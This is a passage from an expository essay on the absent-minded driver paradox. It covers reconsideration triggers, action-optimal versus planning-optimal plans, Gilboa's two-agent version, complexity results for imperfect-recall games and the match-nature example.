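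As ε goes to 0, c approaches 2/3 for the ordinary coin and d approaches 1/3 for the new coin. Halpern and Pass stress that these two answers, which seemed to contradict each other on the road, are consistent here because one plan made in advance contains both. Under that plan, the driver normally exits with probability 1/3, but exits with probability 2/3 if something makes him reconsider.

The trigger also gives the driver states of the kind that Savage's theory requires. A trip contains at most one prompt, so "the prompt came at the first junction" and "the prompt came at the second" cannot both be true. The new coin doesn't affect which one is true, because the driver reaches a prompt at the second junction only by tossing the ordinary coin at the first. When he gets a prompt, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + (1 − ε)c) that he is at the first junction. If prompts are rare and c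 = 2/3, this is close to the frequency belief of 3/5. He can therefore fix his probabilities before comparing coins.

### An inspector for a forgetful machine

In their computational paper, Halpern and Pass describe the same kind of trigger in a form that is easier to picture. Agents choose Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer, to play the game for them, and the computation may reduce the agents' utility. A machine's internal state represents the information it has, so an information set consists of all the sequences of events that leave the machine in the same state. If using memory lowers utility enough, an agent may rationally choose a machine that forgets.

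Halpern and Pass then suppose that at each step, with some small probability ε, a human comes in. She is the agent for whom the machine is playing, and she looks at its state and decides whether to replace it with another machine. They add that this description is still incomplete unless one specifies whether she can come in twice, and they assume that she comes in only once.

A machine for the driver's problem might have a single state for "exit ahead". The inspector sees this state but no count of exits, so she can't tell which junction the car has reached. If the machine continues two times out of three, she has the same reasons as the driver to replace it with one that continues only one time out of three.

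One of Halpern and Pass's main results no longer holds under the inspector's beliefs. They show that, without her, judging a machine in advance and judging it at each state along the way give the same verdict, provided that a change at one state does not increase the machine's complexity on runs that never reach that state. With her, they report, it is easy to construct a machine version of the driver's problem in which some machine is best at the start, yet no machine would satisfy the inspector whenever she came in.

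Her replacement does not have to be a mistake. Suppose the ordinary machine has c = 2/3 and she always installs one with d = 1/3. Putting these numbers into the planning value gives an average payoff of

4/3 + ε/3 − 2ε²/3.

If she comes in at the first junction on every trip, ε is 1 and the average drops to 1, as it did for the driver who revised his plan there every time. But if ε is below 1/2, the replacement raises the average. When visits are rare, the gain is about ε/3 per trip. She makes about 5ε/3 visits per trip, so each visit adds about 0.2 points. The driver who recalculated at every junction expected the same gain but did not get it.

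Piccione and Rubinstein's computer program, which prompts the driver to type Y or N, differs from this machine mainly in how often the prompt appears. A driver who installs the program that continues one time in ten on every trip will do very badly, but even that program raises the average if the inspector installs it and ε is below 0.15. The junction value is the right guide when interventions are rare and random, but a bad one when they happen on every trip.

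### Prompts that favour one junction

The model assumes that the prompt is equally likely at both junctions, which Halpern and Pass list among its many assumptions. Nothing in the driver's tree requires this uniform rate, and changing it changes the answer.

Suppose that prompts are rare but k times as likely at the second junction as at the first, once the driver is there. With the ordinary coin at c = 2/3, the two places where he might be getting a prompt have weights 1 and 2k/3. His belief that he is at the first junction is therefore α = 3/(3 + 2k). Putting this into the earlier formula for the best coin gives

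d = (2 − k) ÷ 3, for k between 0 and 2.

If k is 0, the prompt never comes at the second junction, and the driver keeps his plan of continuing with probability 2/3. If k is 1/2, he should continue with probability 1/2. If k is 1, he should continue with probability 1/3, which is Halpern and Pass's answer. If k is 2 or more, he should exit for certain.

Different triggers can give different values of k. A passenger who is equally likely to wake at any minute of the drive is twice as likely to wake on the approach to the second junction as on the approach to the first if the second approach takes twice as long. The driver should then exit whenever she asks whether he is sure of the way. A passenger who tends to speak up early in a trip and then falls asleep gives a k below 1. In both cases the driver learns something from being asked, though nothing from the content of the question.

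He also gains more from a trigger that favours the second junction. For rare prompts and k up to 2, the gain per trip is about εk²/3, so doubling k from 1 to 2 quadruples it. At k = 0 he gains nothing, even though he knows exactly where he is when the prompt comes, because his original plan was already the best one for a driver with the whole trip ahead of him.

The driver's ignorance about the trigger does not quite answer the charge that assuming a uniform rate is arbitrary. When prompts are rare, the payoff is linear in k, so a driver who is unsure of k can use its average. That average is 1, the value for a uniform rate, only if he gives the right weights to the possibilities that the trigger favours one junction or the other. If he gives even odds to k = 1/2 and k = 2, the average is 5/4 and he should continue with probability 1/4.

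A better reply is that every belief about which junction the driver is at amounts to an assumption about the trigger. The frequency belief of 3/5 is correct for a trigger that does not depend on where the driver is. The path-based belief of 2/3 would be correct for a rare trigger with k = 3/4, and certainty of being at the first junction would be correct for a rare trigger with k = 0. Game theorists who disagree about beliefs may therefore be imagining different reasons for the driver to stop and think, and the decision tree alone does not favour any of these reasons.

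### Prompts that can come again

For simplicity, Halpern and Pass allow only one reconsideration per trip. But a driver who can change his mind once can presumably do so again, and the second change may invalidate the calculation that justified the first.

Dong (2022), in *Incorporating Different Frameworks to Interpret Imperfect Recall*, argues that an absentminded agent who decides for herself where to reconsider cannot do so at just one node of an information set. She does not know whether she has already reconsidered, so if she reconsiders at one node, she must do so at every node of the set along her path. This is true of any agent whose reconsideration is prompted by what she sees. The argument does not apply to an outside trigger, because the driver does not control when the prompt comes. If ε is small and prompts at the two junctions are independent, two prompts on one trip are very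 rare.

They still matter if ε is not small. Suppose that a prompt can come at each junction with probability ε, whatever happened before, and that the driver cannot tell a second prompt from a first. The planning value stays the same, because a driver who gets a second prompt would choose the coin he already has. So the best planned coins in the table are still best. But when he recalculates on the road, he has to count one more possibility, that he got a prompt at the first junction, drove on with probability d and is now getting another. This makes the second junction more likely than before. If he then assumes that his new choice will last for the rest of the trip, he prefers to continue with probability

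d − εd/2

instead of d. For ε = 0.1 the difference is small, about 0.017. At ε = 1 it is 1/3, and the whole of the original conflict is back, with a plan of 2/3 and a revision to 1/3. The single prompt is therefore more than a convenience, since it keeps the driver's plan and his later reasoning in agreement.

The driver's mistake is to assume that his new choice will last. Segal (2000), in *Don't fool yourself to believe you won't fool yourself again*, suggests as a possible solution that the driver consider the utility he will actually have in the future, not the utility he should have. For a driver who may get another prompt, this means allowing for the chance that he will choose again at the next junction. Suppose he allows for this and expects to pick d there too. If he is at the first junction, his present choice will apply at the second only with probability 1 − ε. With this in his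 calculation, the slope is zero exactly at d = 2/3 − (1 − ε)c/2, the coin he planned in the bar, so the difference of εd/2 disappears for every value of ε.

Dong proves a similar general result for a sophisticated agent, who knows that her memory will fail and, when she reassesses the problem, considers how she will evaluate it later. The agent follows what Dong calls a sophisticated recursive calculation rule, in which each evaluation contains the later ones. A plan passes the test based on this rule if and only if it is best at the start.

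Elsewhere in the same work, Dong divides the agent into a planner, who acts before the start, and a series of doers, who act at the nodes. The doers take their beliefs from the plan the planner chose, so a doer's choice no longer determines the belief that is supposed to justify it. Dong finds that the best plan is stable even when several doers may each depart from it, as long as each controls only one action. A planner who knows that the doers will think for themselves can also allow for this when choosing the plan.

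Assuming foresight therefore resolves the worry about repeated prompts, but it also makes the paradox harder to sustain. A driver who expects to reconsider at every junction, and plans for it, no longer has a reason to prefer 1/3. He has one only if reconsideration is rare or he fails to foresee it, and when it is rare, choosing 1/3 is part of the best plan.

### A different problem from the original

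The reconsideration game has chance moves and an extra information set that the driver's tree does not have. The best plan in this game can have a higher expected payoff than any plan in the original. A critic can reasonably object that Halpern and Pass have solved a different problem from the driver's.

Halpern and Pass agree with the first part, saying that allowing reconsideration under imperfect recall "amounts to considering a different but related game". They would say the same of Piccione and Rubinstein's own argument, which also needs a driver who may or may not stop to think. In the original tree, the driver exits or continues at two places, but he never reviews his plan. Asking what he would prefer if he reviewed it requires adding a review to the tree, and the reconsideration game is one precise way to do that.

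As ε goes to 0 and the prompts become rare, the average payoff returns to 4/3 and the ordinary coin approaches the original best plan, 2/3, but the coin for a driver who gets a prompt approaches 1/3. Halpern and Pass use this gap to define a test for plans in the original tree. A plan passes if the best choices with and without a prompt both approach it as the prompts become rare. No plan passes in the driver's case, because the two choices approach different values. A driver using the time-consistent plan, c = 4/9, would keep it when prompted, but he would not pick it as his ordinary coin in the first place.

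So the model supports part of Piccione and Rubinstein's claim, since no single coin is best both for planning and for a rare review on the road. But this is no longer a contradiction, because the driver can tell the two situations apart.

Piccione and Rubinstein had anticipated this outcome. When Aumann, Hart and Perry complained that the two had yet to produce an explicit scenario that displayed a paradox, Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it would be equally hard to produce the barber who shaves all those, and only those, who do not shave themselves. If the critics wanted the driver's reasoning derived from assumptions that make his behaviour consistent, the scenario would by definition contain no paradox. The reconsideration game is such a scenario, since it is explicit and accounts for the revised coin without inconsistency. Whether it resolves the paradox or replaces it depends on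 whether the incomplete story had an answer of its own. Piccione and Rubinstein were not surprised that the paradox disappears once someone adds specific assumptions, and they pointed out that different scholars had added different ones.

### What the driver has to remember

The most awkward assumption is that an agent who changes her plan remembers the change. Halpern and Pass observe that she must, since otherwise she would have no new plan to follow. But under the original information set, the driver carries no information from the first junction to the second. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent must match a chance event that she has since forgotten, and remembering the switch splits an information set in two.

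The model requires the driver to have a rather selective memory. At the second junction he must still have the new coin but not know that he got it one junction ago. Suppose instead that he does know when he got it, and that prompts are rare. At the junction after a prompt, he can then tell where he is and exits. When the prompt comes, he has a probability of 3/5 of being at the first junction. If he continues, he gets 4 if he is at the first junction and 1 if he is at the second, for an average of 2.8. If he exits, he gets 4 only if he is at the second junction, for an average of 1.6. So he should continue for certain, whereas the driver with the selective memory usually exits.

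One can defend the selective version with an idea from the symposium. Piccione and Rubinstein, discussing a proposal by Pierpaolo Battigalli, imagine someone who receives a report too detailed to memorise but who can remember the conclusion about what to do later. The driver could likewise remember his conclusion, "exit two times out of three", and forget everything about how and where he reached it. But he must also refrain from asking himself where the conclusion came from, since the answer would reveal his position.

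The inspector's machine avoids this difficulty. Only the inspector reasons, and only when she comes in. Once installed, the new machine runs until the end of the trip, whether or not it keeps a record of her visit. Its operation doesn't depend on remembering the first junction or on inferring anything from being new. This is probably the most convincing case of an agent who faces the driver's problem, reconsiders at random and rightly prefers the revised coin. But here the inspector reasons and the machine forgets, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein's driver has to do both.

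Halpern and Pass conclude that information sets are too crude for these questions. They prefer a framework in which each agent has an explicit local state that can include her plan and any changes to it. A modeler would start with a tree showing only the uncertainty that even a player with perfect memory would have, then specify what the agent's procedure keeps track of. Piccione and Rubinstein had welcomed an early version of this approach as the symposium's only attempt to enrich the standard model in this direction.

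### When he forgets the new choice

If the driver forgets the new coin as well, a prompt lets him change only what he does at the present junction. To represent this, Halpern and Pass use the same tree but group its nodes differently. The new grouping puts a driver who got a prompt at the first junction and drove on in the same information set as one who has never had a prompt, so at the second junction he goes back to his ordinary coin.

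For a rare prompt and an ordinary coin of c = 2/3, the new coin's value is easy to work out. If he is at the first junction, he continues with probability d and then has an expected payoff of 2, for a total of 2d. If he is at the second, he gets 4 − 3d. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives

1.2d + 1.6 − 1.2d = 1.6.

The coin makes no difference. A change to d = 1/3 would still gain him 1 point at the second junction, but he would now lose 2/3 of a point at the first, because he would toss the cautious new coin first and the ordinary one afterwards. When he remembered the change, he lost only 1/3 of a point at the first junction. He therefore gains from reconsidering only if he remembers the change, and otherwise has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar.

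When prompts are not rare, it again matters whether they can recur. If they come independently at each junction and leave no trace, they only give the driver another way to randomize. He continues with the same overall probability, εd + (1 − ε)c, at both junctions, so he cannot do better than 4/3. With ε = 0.1, he could continue for certain after a prompt and about 63% of the time otherwise, and he would earn the same as under his original plan.

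If each trip can include only one prompt, the driver still has a small advantage. A prompt at the first junction rules out another at the second, so a prompt is weak evidence that he is at the first. With ε = 0.1, his best plan is to always continue after a prompt and to continue about 62% of the time without one, for an average payoff of about 1.345. The gain over 4/3 is roughly ε², compared with ε/3 for a driver who keeps his new coin.

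## A change that applies at one junction only

A driver who forgets his new coin can change only what he does at the junction where he is. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied to Piccione and Rubinstein in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. They hold that every absentminded driver is in this position, whatever set him thinking. He can't determine his action at the other junction, because he isn't there. But any reasoning that is sound at one junction is also sound at the other, and he knows this.

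These two observations give a test for plans. The driver supposes that he follows a plan at the other junction and asks whether he would gain by departing from it at this one. If he would not, he can follow the plan at both junctions without wanting to break it. Aumann, Hart and Perry call such a plan action-optimal, and they call a plan planning-optimal if it is best when judged from the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein call this test the modified multiself approach, because it treats the driver as several selves who each control a single action.

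### The best plan passes

A change at one junction only does not improve on the driver's best plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3. Exiting and continuing are each worth 1.6, as with a new coin that he forgets after one toss, so he may as well keep to the coin he chose in the bar.

For a driver who normally continues with probability c, exiting now has a payoff only at the second junction and is worth 4c/(1 + c). Continuing now leads either to the second junction, where he uses his usual coin, or to the motel, and is worth (4 − 2c)/(1 + c). These are equal only at c = 2/3, so no other coin passes. The time-consistent plan, c = 4/9, fails because continuing is then worth 28/13 and exiting only 16/13. A driver on that plan would not want a new coin for the rest of the trip, but he would prefer to continue at this one junction if he would still use his old coin at the next.

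The tie at c = 2/3 also depends on the frequency belief. With the path-based belief of 2/3, continuing would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3.

### Why the best plan always passes

The result holds for other trees and payoffs too, and a little algebra shows why. Pretend for a moment that the driver could continue with probability a at the first junction and b at the second. His planning value would be

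a(4 − 3b) = 4a − 3ab.

If he raises a by a small amount, the planning value changes by 4 − 3b times that amount. If he raises b, it changes by −3a times the amount. A permitted plan has a = b = c, so raising c raises both, and the two effects add up:

slope of the planning value = 1 × (4 − 3c) + c × (−3) = 4 − 6c.

In the first product, 1 is the probability of reaching the first junction and 4 − 3c is what he gains there by continuing instead of exiting. In the second product, c is the probability of reaching the second junction and −3 is his gain from continuing there. For any information set with these two actions, the general rule is

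slope = the sum, over every node x in the set, of P(x) × (payoff from continuing at x − payoff from exiting at x),

where P(x) is again the probability of reaching x, and the agent follows the old plan everywhere else.

The frequency belief in x is P(x) divided by the sum of all these probabilities. Dividing the right-hand side by that sum therefore gives what the driver at a junction expects to gain by continuing here. The sum is positive, so dividing by it doesn't change the sign. So at a junction the driver prefers to continue when the slope is positive, prefers to exit when it is negative, and is indifferent when it is zero.

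If the best plan has c strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero and he is indifferent between exiting and continuing. If the best plan is to exit always, the slope at c = 0 cannot be positive, so he has no wish to continue. If it is to continue always, the slope at c = 1 cannot be negative, so he has no wish to exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, describe this agreement between planning and acting as a general phenomenon. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, use the same identity for any number of actions and information sets, and trace it to Piccione and Rubinstein's original article.

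The argument needs a coin, however, because the slope describes small changes, and a driver without a coin can only switch between always exiting and always continuing. A driver who always continues would again rather exit now. A driver who always exits must be at the first junction, and if he continues just this once, he will exit at the next and get home for 4. So neither plan is action-optimal. Wei Dai, in an online post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, lists this among the drawbacks of action-optimality, since "always continue" is clearly the better plan when the driver chooses in the bar. The reply therefore does not resolve the version without a coin, which Piccione and Rubinstein regarded as fully paradoxical and their critics thought uninteresting.

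The argument also assumes ordinary information sets, which divide the decision points into separate groups. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, relaxes this assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan is not action-optimal. The groups might not be separate if, for example, a driver recognised the second junction on reaching it but could not tell at the first that he was not at the second. Board also shows that an agent with more information may then do worse than one with less.

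### Three exits

Passing the test does not make a plan the best one. Aumann, Hart and Perry show this themselves with a highway that has three identical exits. The first pays 7, the second 0 and the third 22, and driving past all three pays 2. For a driver who continues with probability c,

planning value = 7(1 − c) + 22c²(1 − c) + 2c³ = 7 − 7c + 22c² − 20c³.

The slope is −7 + 44c − 60c², which is zero at c = 7/30 and c = 1/2, so both of these plans pass. Always continuing fails, but always exiting passes because the slope at c = 0 is −7. A driver who always exits knows that he is at the first exit, and continuing once would only take him to the second, where he would exit with a payoff of 0.

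| Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip | Expected payoff at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | about 6.31 | about 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 50/7, about 7.14 |

The plan c = 7/30 is at the bottom of a dip in the planning value, so a small change in either direction would raise that value. It passes because the slope is zero at the bottom of a dip as well as at the top of a hill. The plan c = 1/2 is at the top of a hill, though its planning value is lower than that of always exiting.

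The problem comes from the figure of 50/7. In the bar, always exiting is better than c = 1/2 by half a point, but at a junction c = 1/2 seems better by a seventh of a point. It also passes the test that is supposed to govern decisions there.

To see where 50/7 comes from, suppose the driver makes 800 trips with c = 1/2. He takes the first exit on 400 trips, the second on 200 and the third on 100, and drives past all of them on the other 100. He collects 2,800 + 0 + 2,200 + 200 = 5,200 points, or 6.5 per trip. He meets 800 first junctions, 400 second junctions and 200 third junctions, 1,400 in all. If he writes down the trip's final payoff at every junction he meets, he counts each trip that reaches the third junction three times. The payoffs he writes down add up to 2,800 + 0 + 6,600 + 600 = 10,000 points, and 10,000/1,400 is 50/7. Trips worth 22 include three junctions, so they count for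 more in this average than in the average per trip that he uses in the bar.

### Who chooses among the plans that pass

Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the driver at a junction cannot choose between the plans that pass. A game with several players can have several equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player would gain by changing only her own choice. One player cannot decide which equilibrium the group will be in, because she doesn't control the others' choices. Something outside the game, such as custom, has to settle it. Likewise, the driver at one junction doesn't control what he does at the others. Because he is absentminded, his selves at the different junctions can coordinate only in the bar before the trip, where they would settle on always exiting.

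dadadarren (2021) criticizes this answer in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Even when the players are different people, it is quite plausible that each will pick the equilibrium with the highest payoff and expect the others to do the same. If the driver at a junction believes that c = 1/2 is worth 50/7 and always exiting is worth 7, absentmindedness does not explain why he should settle for less. dadadarren also objects that the junction value has no effect on the choice, because the best plan in the bar always passes and the driver always ends up choosing it, whatever it appears to be worth on the road. dadadarren considers the junction value fallacious because it relies on probabilities about which junction is "here", and such probabilities, in dadadarren's view, are not valid.

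The commenter JBlack agrees that the driver should always exit but accepts such probabilities. JBlack thinks the junction value is calculated correctly but is the wrong quantity to use, because it averages over decisions and the driver is paid per trip. JBlack also objects that a driver who switches to c = 1/2 must suppose that he was already using it at earlier junctions. He would have had to adopt it at the first junction, where he knows that it is a mistake, and he has no evidence that he did. The post's author replies that the driver need not have switched from anything, because he could set off without a plan and think about exits only when he sees one.

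JBlack also says that the junction value peaks at exactly c = 1/2 when the coin and the belief move together, and suspects that the payoffs were chosen to put the peak there. The peak is actually at about c = 0.495, which supports dadadarren's reply that the plans come from looking for stable points, not from maximising this average.

A better defence of Aumann, Hart and Perry than the comparison with custom is that the figures 7 and 50/7 belong to drivers with different beliefs. A driver who knows that he planned to exit always is certain to be at the first junction. From there, c = 1/2 for the rest of the trip is worth 6.5, and continuing just once is worth nothing. The 50/7 is the expectation of someone who has been using c = 1/2 and may therefore be well past the first junction. So a driver who remembers his plan never has a choice between the two figures.

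This defence does not help a driver who has no plan. All three plans pass, and he made no agreement in the bar to appeal to. Wei Dai asks why he should not work out at each junction which plan is best as judged from the start, and carry it out, and notes that Aumann, Hart and Perry never argue against this. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai favours, tells agents to do roughly the same. The proposal selects the right plan on both highways and works without a coin. But it never uses the driver's belief about where he is, and a commenter under Wei Dai's post concedes that this is not very satisfying as an account of what he should think.

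### One change or two

Piccione and Rubinstein accept that a driver might reason in the way Aumann, Hart and Perry describe, but see no compelling reason to make this the only way of understanding the tree. Aumann, Hart and Perry had dismissed the idea that the driver can control his choice at the next junction from this one, because it would require a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in reply what mysterious process convinces the driver that a change he makes now will happen only once. He knows that he may soon face identical circumstances, so his choice now looks like good evidence of what he will do then.

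The two observations behind the test are in tension here. If any sound reasoning applies at both junctions, a reason to exit at this one is also a reason to exit at the other. Yet to work out what exiting is worth, the driver has to assume that he will not act on that reason at the other junction. One can answer that he needs this assumption only to check a plan. If the plan passes, he never departs from it, so he never has to believe that he is about to make a one-off change. This answer works for a driver whose plan passes, but not for one whose plan fails, because he does find a reason to depart from it and then has to consider whether he would find the same reason at the next junction.

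A one-off change is also an example of the behaviour that made the driver's original reasoning suspect, since, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, no plan chosen at the start could produce it. They warn that the estimated payoff of a large change may be unreasonable, because it extends the slope at the old plan in a straight line. In the two-exit highway, for example, suppose the driver normally continues with probability 1/3, for an average of 1 point per trip, and considers continuing for certain. Doing so only at the first junction would gain 2 points per trip, and doing so only at the second would lose 2/3 of a point. Adding both effects to his average gives 7/3, but a driver who continues for certain at both junctions always ends up at the motel, for 1 point. The test is reliable for the best plan because the straight line is level there.

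Other assumptions fall between controlling one action and controlling the rest of the trip. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a proposal by Pierpaolo Battigalli, in which a person who reconsiders controls her present action and her actions at any information set that the original plan would never have reached. She cannot change instructions that her later selves are already following, but she can instruct selves who had none. Every best plan passes Battigalli's test, and every plan that passes is action-optimal but may not be the best. For the driver, the proposal is equivalent to controlling only the present action, because he has only one information set and every plan reaches it.

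### Two agents who take turns

If the driver's selves cannot control one another, it seems natural to treat them as separate people, as Itzhak Gilboa does in his symposium paper, *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*. He argues that one can and should formulate decision problems so that no information set contains more than one decision node on any path. He considers this a consequence of classical decision theory and attributes the paradox to a decision tree that violates the theory's foundations.

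His version of the problem has two agents, A and B. A fair coin decides which of them acts at the first junction, and the other acts at the second if the car gets that far. Neither knows whether she is first or second, and they share the driver's payoff. If A continues with probability a and B with probability b, the average of the two orders is

½a(4 − 3b) + ½b(4 − 3a) = 2a + 2b − 3ab.

A gains from raising a when 2 − 3b is positive, gains from lowering it when 2 − 3b is negative, and is indifferent when b is 2/3. The same is true for B with the letters exchanged. The only equilibrium in which both agents do the same thing is therefore a = b = 2/3, which is also the driver's best plan and has a payoff of 4/3.

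Gilboa's tree also yields the frequency belief without any special assumption. A acts first in half of all trips. In the other half, she acts second if B continues, which happens with probability b. These two cases cannot occur on the same trip, so by Bayes' rule, the probability that she is first when called on is 1/(1 + b), or 3/5 if b is 2/3. Each agent acts at most once, so neither forgets anything. They are uncertain only about the coin and about each other.

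But the game has another equilibrium, in which A always continues and B always exits. Each choice is the best response to the other. When A goes first, A continues and B then exits, for a payoff of 4. When B goes first, B exits at once, for a payoff of 0. The average payoff is 2, and Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this is more than any plan in the original problem can achieve.

The agents can choose differently because each has a name, whereas the driver's junctions have no labels to distinguish them. Suppose someone painted one exit sign red and the other blue, tossing a fair coin to decide which came first. The colours wouldn't tell the driver which junction was first, but he could plan to exit at red and continue at blue, and he would average 2. He can't make that plan if the signs are identical. Gilboa's game matches the driver's problem only if both agents must use the same lottery,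 which is the requirement the information set already expressed.

Most game theorists treat a game as a physical description of a situation, and others treat it as a description of how the players perceive it. Piccione and Rubinstein think the two-agent game is neither. They find it hard to believe that anyone at a junction thinks of himself as two selves, equally likely to act first, each taking the other's behaviour as given. They also object to Gilboa's claim that the language of agents is right for every dynamic game, because that language rules out by definition that the driver controls what he does at a later junction. The paradox is bound to disappear from a model in which one cannot even describe a driver changing his mind about the rest of the trip.

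### Copies of one person

Gilboa's agents could be exact copies of a single person. Whether the copies face the same problem as one forgetful driver depends on what they know, when they decide and who receives the payoff for the car's destination.

JBlack describes a case that comes very close. A lottery assigns as many people as there are junctions, one to each. They are all good at decision theory and reason alike, and they know this. Each states the probability with which the car should continue if it reaches her, and all receive the payoff for the place where the car ends up. By symmetry, they look for the best common probability, which is 2/3 for two exits and 0 for the highway with three. Since they decide without learning whether the car will reach them, they have no belief to revise, and nothing like 50/7 appears in their calculation.

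The result changes if only people who make a decision collect a payoff, and each collects it in full. JBlack imagines a road with 1,000 junctions, where turning off at the first pays $100, at the second nothing, and at any later one $101. Driving to the end pays nothing. A single driver who turns off with probability 2% at each junction averages $99.00 per trip, so he should turn off at the first and take the $100. But if a different person decides at each junction the car reaches, about 50 people decide on a typical trip, and nearly all of them collect $101. Each person who gets to decide can expect $100.92 under the 2% rule, so she should prefer it to always turning off, which gives $100 to the one person who decides. Similarly, on the three-exit highway, c = 1/2 is a better rule than always exiting if a different person makes each decision and is paid separately. Such a person should expect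 50/7, and the absentminded driver's only mistake is applying that number to himself.

Copying also limits each decision to one junction. A copy has no later junction of her own where she could use a new coin, so the conflict between the driver's plan and a revision for the rest of the trip cannot arise. The remaining question is whether she should treat her choice as a sign of what the other copy does. The observation that a person controls only her own action is more persuasive for copies than for the driver, who may well be on his way to the next junction.

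The standard definition of an information set already separates these cases, because a set contains the decision nodes of only one player. Two copies have two information sets, and neither set occurs twice on a path. Theorists who allow only such trees therefore have to model the driver as a team. Kuhn's 1953 definition had this effect, and some recent mathematical work has the same limit. For example, *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) develops methods for games without absentmindedness. Like Gilboa, Rapsch (2025) appeals to foundations, writing in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* that game-theoretic terms must ultimately rest on the first principles of decision theory. Rapsch begins from the classical idea of an act as a function from states to consequences. The driver's junctions are not states of that kind, because they depend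 on his acts.

Excluding repeated visits is reasonable for proving general theorems, but it is less convincing as an answer to Piccione and Rubinstein. Some machines pass twice through the same internal state, and describing one as a team doesn't show what happens if its owner replaces it halfway through a run.

### What is easy to find and what is hard

Since 2023, computer scientists have worked out how hard it is to find a plan that passes the one-junction test and how hard it is to find the best plan. Their interest is partly practical. Tewolde and colleagues mention poker programs designed to forget unimportant details of earlier play, which leaves more capacity for the present situation.

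Both questions are about polynomials, expressions such as 4c − 3c². The planning value of any plan is a polynomial in the probabilities that the plan assigns to actions. Conversely, one can build a tree with imperfect recall for any polynomial. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) concludes that, at least in theory, solving such decision problems is equivalent to maximising polynomials over sets of probabilities. Absentmindedness produces higher powers. The driver's polynomial contains a square because he can continue twice at the same information set.

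A plan passes the test if, at every information set, the polynomial is level or slopes downwards in every direction the agent could change her lottery. Mathematicians call such a point a first-order optimum or a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, although it may be a local minimum, as c = 7/30 is. Tewolde and colleagues call the plan a CDT equilibrium, after causal decision theory, under which an agent counts only what her present choice causes. Checking whether a plan passes is easy because the value of a one-off change is linear in the new lottery, so it is enough to try each action by itself.

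Finding such a plan is fairly easy as well. Tewolde and colleagues show that if a moderately small error is acceptable, a plan can be found in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. For extremely small errors, they and others have shown that the task is as hard as any in a class called CLS, whose problems can be solved by moving steadily uphill on a smooth surface. Computer scientists doubt that all CLS problems have fast solutions, but they believe them to be easier than NP-complete problems, which are the hardest problems whose answers can be checked quickly.

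Deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff, even approximately, is NP-complete. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it stays hard when the tree has no chance events and only one information set, which no path visits more than twice. The driver's tree has this form, but his problem is simple because he has two actions and therefore only one probability to choose. The difficulty comes from having many actions. Gimbert and colleagues note that problems for one player are hard even without absentmindedness. They also identify a new class of forgetful players whose problems can be solved quickly by reordering the actions until the forgetting takes a milder form.

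Tewolde and colleagues also study a stricter test, in which the agent assumes that a new lottery would apply at every visit to the information set, including past ones. They name it after evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence of what the agent does elsewhere. Every best plan passes this test, and every plan that passes it also passes the one-junction test. If there is only one information set, only best plans pass, so both 7/30 and 1/2 would fail on the three-exit highway. Nobody knows a simple way to check whether a plan passes the stricter test, and finding one that does is generally harder than finding one that passes the one-junction test.

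The loss from relying on the easier test can vary greatly. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, a driver passes three exits that look alike. The third is worth 6 and every other outcome is worth 0. A driver who always exits gets 0, yet his plan passes the test, because continuing once would only take him to the second exit, where he would turn off and get 0 again. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives an average of 8/9. In other examples, which have more than one information set, the best plan can do better than a passing plan by an arbitrarily large factor.

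Even the best plan may yield much less than a player could get with memory. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) study how much a player would gain from perfect recall. The gain has no general limit, but they derive limits that depend on the chance events in the tree and on how many times a path can return to the same information set. With perfect recall, the driver on the two-exit highway would get home every night, for a payoff of 4, which is three times the expected payoff of his best plan without it.

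Because plans that pass the one-junction test are easier to find, Tewolde and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning is better suited to agents with limited computing power. The highway with payoffs 7, 0, 22 and 2 suggests some caution. Suppose a driver there adjusts his coin a little after each trip, always in the direction that raises his average. He will end up always exiting only if he starts with a probability of continuing below 7/30. If he starts above that, he will settle at 1/2 and average half a point less per trip than if he always exited.

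## Forgetting what chance did: a problem without repeated visits

A theorist who rejects trees with repeated visits, as Gilboa does, can set aside the absent-minded driver example. But a best plan can look wrong partway through even if no path passes through the same information set twice. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, this happens to an agent who forgets something she has seen.

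Halpern and Pass call the example the match-nature game. Chance goes left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. She can then stop, for a payoff of 2, or continue. If she continues, she forgets what chance did and tries to match it by choosing left or right. If chance went left, she gets 3 for choosing left and −6 for choosing right. If chance went right, she gets −2 for left and 4 for right.

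The agent has one decision node after chance goes left and another after it goes right, and she can tell them apart. The two nodes where she has to match are indistinguishable to her, so they form one information set, the matching set. Every path passes through this set at most once.

The agent's forgetting also differs in kind from the driver's. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that perfect recall combines three independent requirements. A player must never forget what she did, must never forget what she knew, and must be able to tell past, present and future apart. The owner of the safe forgets what she did, the agent in the match-nature game forgets what she knew, and the driver cannot tell whether a junction is behind him or still ahead.

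### The best plan and the tempting switch

Without repeated visits, randomizing cannot improve on the best fixed plan, so comparing the fixed plans is enough. The table leaves out only the two plans in which she continues after one of chance's moves and then always chooses the wrong direction.

| After chance goes left | After chance goes right | Choice at the matching set | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
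| Stop | Continue | Right | 3 |
| Continue | Stop | Left | 2.5 |
| Stop | Stop | Never needed | 2 |
| Continue | Continue | Left | 0.5 |
| Continue | Continue | Right | −1 |

The best plan is to stop after left, and to continue after right and choose right. She gets 2 half the time and 4 the other half.

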